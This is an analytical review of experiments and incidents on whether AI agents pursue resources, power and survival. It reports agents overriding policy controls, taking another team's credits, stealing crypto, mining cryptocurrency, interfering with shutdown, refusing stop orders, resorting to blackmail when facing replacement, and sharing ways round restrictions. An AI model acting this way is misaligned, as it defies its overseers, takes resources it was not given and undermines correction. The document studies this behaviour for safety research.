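Telling the agents that success was critical had no effect, but blocking the official route made them about nine times as likely to take the shortcut. When the policy permitted the shortcut, they used it 17 times if it helped and only once if it didn't. This pattern fits means-end reasoning well and rules out a blind habit of taking whatever is available, but it could also come from a more flexible habit, learned over many training tasks, of doing whatever completes the task. Such a habit may be hard to distinguish from reasoning based on behavior alone.

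Unclear instructions explain some of the cases, since a vague policy raised the count from 4 to 14, but they explain the rest poorly. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three language models review the records of all 86 cases, and the review confirmed 83 as real shortcuts. One of the three was also among the ten models tested. In 69 of the 83, the agent had opened the policy or another document that stated the limits before it acted. In 74 it had tried the official route first, and in 78 it said it took the shortcut because it was useful for the job.

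The agents rarely showed signs of suspecting a test. A search of their messages and readable reasoning found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs. The agent took the shortcut in one of these cases, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had wondered whether it was in a safety exercise. Agents may have suspected a test in other runs without writing it down.

In one pair of runs, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 both had the opportunity to take credits from another team. Each had scaled down its services and asked for an extension but was still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from the other team and noted that the finance department could sort it out later. It took only what it was missing, as one would expect from an agent with a bounded goal.

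The overall rate of 5.1% is a poor measure of how much these agents want resources. When the official route was open, they finished the job in 98.9% of runs, so by the plane-ticket test they had little reason to take the shortcut, whatever their goals were. The runs with the official route blocked are a better test of the pursuit claim, because the shortcut was then the only way to finish. Agents took it in only 18% of those runs. An agent that cared only about the job should have taken the shortcut whenever it could, so either the rules had some influence on the agents or the agents often failed to find a way round them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the difference matters a great deal for more capable agents, which would find a way more often.

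A small follow-up suggests that the available alternatives also matter. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the two Gemini models on the three worst jobs with the official route blocked, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the models to report problems instead of breaking policy, putting the specific rule in the prompt, and giving them an official way to record that they were stuck, which counted as finishing the job. In one of the remaining cases, the agent filed the report that it was stuck, but only after overriding the controls and completing the rollout.

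### Taking more than the job requires

An agent that borrows 500 credits to cover a shortfall of 500 is taking only what it needs, which is far from hoarding. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether agents gather more access or resources than their work requires. It put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave each ten jobs in a row, such as creating a user account that can only read the system logs. An agent that also gave itself permanent administrator rights while doing this would count as seeking power.

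In 2,800 jobs, a language model acting as judge flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them, or 1.4% of all jobs. After correction for the judge's mistakes, the rate ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the behaviour was unnecessary changes to the machine. The judges' average score for acquiring resources was only 0.87% before correction.

Even the highest rate may overstate how often agents seek power. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of the jobs still to come, and after finishing one it often started the next without waiting for instructions, guessing from the name what to do. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of these cases to confusion or hallucination, since an agent that misunderstands the extent of its job can behave just like one that seeks more power.

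The judge could also have missed some cases. It caught every case in which the researchers told a model outright to acquire extra privileges, but this shows only that it recognizes blatant ones. Human reviewers checked a sample of the jobs that the judge had passed as harmless, found nothing wrong and assumed that the rest were harmless too.

Half of the runs included a threat to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. If survival were a strong motive, this should have increased power-seeking, but the judge flagged 1% of jobs with the threat alone and 2% with no threat. Claude Opus 4.6 did react to the threat, but by improving its work. It went back to repair jobs it had failed earlier and openly said it wanted to get above 70%. It may have wanted to avoid termination, or it may have read the 70% as part of its assignment.

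Some agents also refused an order to stop. During a run, the researchers sent a security alert, with an agreed code, telling the agent to abandon its task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts. Claude's stated reason was that the alert came in a user's message and might be from an impostor who had stolen the code. The researchers could not send Claude a system message in the middle of a conversation. Developers train models to be suspicious of strangers who claim authority. That training and the wrong channel are enough to explain most of the refusals, without any resistance to human control. Such refusals would still be a serious problem in a real emergency.

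Power-seeking was much more common on jobs that took longer. The judge flagged 1.0% of jobs that agents finished in five turns or fewer and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20 turns. Grok 4 Fast, which was flagged least often, gave up on hard jobs after four or five turns and completed at most 43% of its work. As with the blocked route in *Instrumental Choices*, agents misbehaved when they kept going after the ordinary methods had failed. This makes it hard to predict how greater ability would affect power-seeking. A more capable agent might misbehave less on these jobs because it would find them easy, but people would also give it harder ones, and it would know more ways to get past an obstacle.

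### Resisting shutdown

The best-known experiments on survival come from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. In September 2025 it reported experiments in which agents had to solve a short series of sums, running a command to get each new one. After a few sums, the agent received a warning that its next request would shut down its machine. It could allow the shutdown and leave its task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown.

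Palisade found that OpenAI's o4-mini interfered with shutdown in 23.4% of runs, even though it was instructed to allow it. BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, published a small replication by a participant in one of its programmes. The rate in the replication was about 15% in 100 runs, which is a reasonable match for a sample of that size.

Researchers at Google DeepMind offered a more ordinary explanation. The agent had been told to finish the sums and to let itself be shut down, but not which took priority. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro that shutdown came first, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in every run when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced. The participant in BlueDot's programme tried similar wording on o4-mini and found no interference in 100 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of interference could still be as high as about 3%.

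The DeepMind team also found signs that Gemini may have treated the situation as a test. Gemini sometimes failed to comply even after a warning that a shutdown might come, and in 89% of those cases it raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the challenge. Easy sums followed by a sudden, dramatic message do look like a puzzle, and an agent that treats them as one might also treat getting round the shutdown as part of the task. Palisade clarified its instructions and still found some resistance. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording, it worked less well than their own, so the result depends heavily on the wording of the rule.

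These experiments are good evidence against agents strongly wanting to survive for its own sake, but much weaker evidence against their wanting to survive as a means to an end. An agent could recognize that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its sums and still give more weight to a clear order. In another of DeepMind's tests, the order to shut down came after the agent had handed in its answers, and every model complied every time. That counts against a survival instinct, but the instrumental argument also predicts it, because the agent had already finished its task.

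If the agents were following instrumental reasoning that a clear order could override, their obedience would depend on somebody thinking of the right order in advance. That is easy for shutdown, which is a well-known concern, but harder for the many other strategies a more capable agent might find, as Arbital's "nearest unblocked strategy" problem suggests. Designers may not need to anticipate each case if today's models will follow a general instruction that their users' wishes always come first. The shutdown tests did not test this, because their instructions were specifically about shutdown.

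In some experiments, means-end reasoning doesn't seem to be the main explanation for what the models did. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues mention tests by Anthropic in which models working for fictional companies resorted to extortion and leaked information. In one version, the company planned to replace the model with a newer one that had exactly the same goals. An agent that cared only about those goals would have had little reason to resist, yet most models still resorted to blackmail. Some doubted that the replacement really shared their goals, which would make resistance rational. Others just asserted that self-preservation was important, which reads more like something from the many stories about machines that resist being shut down.

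Models may also protect each other. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research on "peer preservation", in which AI models acted to keep other models from being shut down. One suggested explanation is that they were imitating people, who often protect loved ones and even strangers. Another is that they were generally reluctant to harm other agents. Rescuing another model usually doesn't help a model with its own task, so Bostrom's argument doesn't predict it unless the other model is useful. If imitation can make a model protect its peers, it could also explain some cases where a model protects itself.

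### Useless keys

A simpler experiment distinguishes being able to use something helpful from being drawn to it whether or not it helps. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to find its way across a grid to a goal square. They gave it a view of the whole grid and explained in the prompt what keys and doors do.

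When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off the best path, 75% were toward the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in an identical grid without a key.

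So the model could plan with an instrumental goal, but it was also drawn to keys for some other reason. Picking up a key that might be useful makes sense when an agent doesn't know what lies ahead, but here the model could see that there was no door. Imitation is a plausible explanation, because keys in written descriptions of games nearly always have a purpose. Training might also have rewarded the model for using whatever objects a task provides. Langosco's agents had earlier learned to collect keys they had no chests for, but training in that same game had taught them to value keys. Arghal and colleagues did not train their model on grids at all.

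This result is a reason not to infer too much when an agent collects things. If a small model goes out of its way for a useless key, a larger one might gather passwords or files for equally poor reasons. The experiment can't show whether it would, because a better reasoner might ignore useless objects and the grid contained nothing that would be valuable for many different purposes.

### Whether reinforcement teaches the habit

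If habits from training are the cause, instrumental behaviour should change as training proceeds. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* examines successive saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Each version answered the same 76 questions about scenarios such as evading shutdown or copying itself, and another model judged whether the answers contained power-seeking reasoning.

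| Stage of training | Answers with power-seeking reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25% |
| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| Final version | 12% |

A comparison of only the versions before and after reinforcement learning would not have shown the peak. Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, while the model was learning which answers people prefer, and later training more than reversed it. This is evidence against the idea that rewarding a model for success always makes it more inclined to seek power. A larger model in the same family showed a similar overall fall, from 36% to 22%.

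The peak is the least certain part of the curve. A second judge agreed with the first on 88% of answers from the final version but on only 55% of those from step 200, which is little better than chance. The researchers also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. If the model learned to reason for longer, some of its later answers might have been cut off before they reached a plan, though nobody has shown that this happened.

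The training tasks were also short and self-contained. A second computer doesn't help a model solve an equation, so there was little opportunity to reward acquiring one. Arbital suggests that reinforcement could teach a system to seek computing power. A much better test of this would be to train an agent for weeks on projects where extra computing power helps. The falling rate also doesn't show how a model would act with real tools, because these questions score what it writes about a scenario.

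### Agents with nothing to do

In all of these tests, the agent had an assigned task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents built on six leading models no task and told them they could do what they wanted. They had a memory that lasted from one cycle to the next and could send messages to a human operator. He ran each model three times, for ten cycles per run.

In seven of the 18 runs, the agents set themselves projects. One agent, built on OpenAI's o3, studied how ants find routes, invented a variation on a known ant-inspired algorithm and wrote a simulation it couldn't run. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves, for example by predicting their next action. In the other seven, they turned to philosophy, mostly about their own nature. No agent asked for greater capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to keep running after its session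 ended.

This is the clearest available evidence that current models don't seek resources when they have nothing to use them for, but the setting gave them few opportunities to do so. They had no money, no access to other computers and no ability to run programs, so they could gain resources only by asking. The absence of requests is also compatible with the convergence thesis, which concerns agents that have goals to pursue. Writing about the Ship of Theseus, as these agents were content to do, requires no extra computing power. Testing the thesis would require giving such agents a lasting goal that more resources would help them achieve, then seeing whether their requests changed.

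The agents did seek knowledge, and one said it would build up "a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration". But Szeider's instructions described the agents as designed for continuous exploration and told them to choose what to explore, so they were at least partly following instructions.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let models choose freely, with less encouragement to explore. In a text game, players choose which of six potions to brew and try to discover its recipe. They can spend 144 rounds as they like, then take a surprise test on all the potions. The researchers compared five models with 175 people.

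People tended to learn one recipe after another and then practise them, though nobody rewarded them for it. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B more often found a recipe that worked and kept repeating it. They succeeded more often than people during the free rounds but did much worse in the surprise test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, explored widely and scored almost perfectly. Asking GPT-5 and Qwen3 to reason step by step reduced the gap between practice and test but didn't remove it.

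Most of these models therefore lacked the curiosity that people showed, but they might still seek information they needed. A model that expects no test and wants only to brew something successfully in each round gains nothing from learning a second recipe, so it is right to repeat the one that works. The experiment didn't test whether such a model would start exploring if it expected to need the other recipes later, as the convergence argument predicts.

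### Money, data and computing power that nobody assigned

Agents have taken several things they had no right to in real use, or in tests close to it. In most of the reported cases, the taking was clearly connected to an assigned task. According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, an OpenAI agent in a test needed to pay a transaction fee, so it found a badly protected account and used the money in it. This is an almost perfect example of acquiring a resource as a means to an end, in this case an assigned task.

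Agents can also go to great lengths to get information, even for a modest task. *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (Amir, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent admitted that agents it was testing had made more than 2,600 attempts over 11 days to get past the defences of a map service belonging to its rival Alibaba. The agents were trying to find out which gate people use at a zoo. A person would probably have given up sooner, but an agent can try again with very little effort.

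In another case, the resource was a place to communicate. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents on test tasks took over a German programmers' wiki between May and June 2026 and posted more than 10,000 messages, sharing answers and advice on getting round their restrictions. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and was relaying a warning from China's security ministry about an American company, so its description of the agents' intentions deserves some caution. If the account is right, the wiki helped many agents with different tasks, which is close to what Bostrom means by a convergent instrumental goal. But agents running on the same or similar models could also have copied one another's messages once a few had started.

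None of these reports gives a rate. An agent that does something alarming once in 100,000 jobs will produce ten incidents in a million jobs, and newspapers will report only those ten. Unlike sandbox tests, incidents can show that a behaviour is possible with real tools and real property, but they can't show that most agents, or even many, would do the same.

The case that people most often connect with the thesis, and the hardest to explain, is that of ROME, an agent trained by an Alibaba-backed team. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers early one morning. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attack. They then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had probed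 the internal network, opened an unauthorized connection to an outside machine and used some of the processors assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency.

None of the task prompts asked for this, and the tasks didn't require it. The team called the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) also mentioned the long-standing warnings about convergent instrumental goals. The connection is natural because cryptocurrency is money, a standard example of a general-purpose resource.

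There is little evidence, however, that ROME sought resources in general. In the other cases the agent needed the money or the map to finish a job, but the mining had no known use in any of ROME's tasks. The team's account includes no reasoning by the agent about what the money was for and no attempt to spend it. The mining also used up computing power, which an agent that sought resources in general should also have valued.

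Imitation seems at least as likely an explanation. The team had trained the model on code from about a million software repositories and on records of people working at a command line, and instructions for mining are common on the internet. An agent tries many commands during reinforcement learning, and some of them could have come from such text without being part of a plan. The behaviour recurred in several runs, which makes a single accident unlikely but is consistent with a learned pattern. If the episodes with mining earned high rewards for other reasons, training would have strengthened the pattern. Checking the rewards for those episodes would help show whether this happened. An experiment could also offer the agent something to buy and test whether it mined more.
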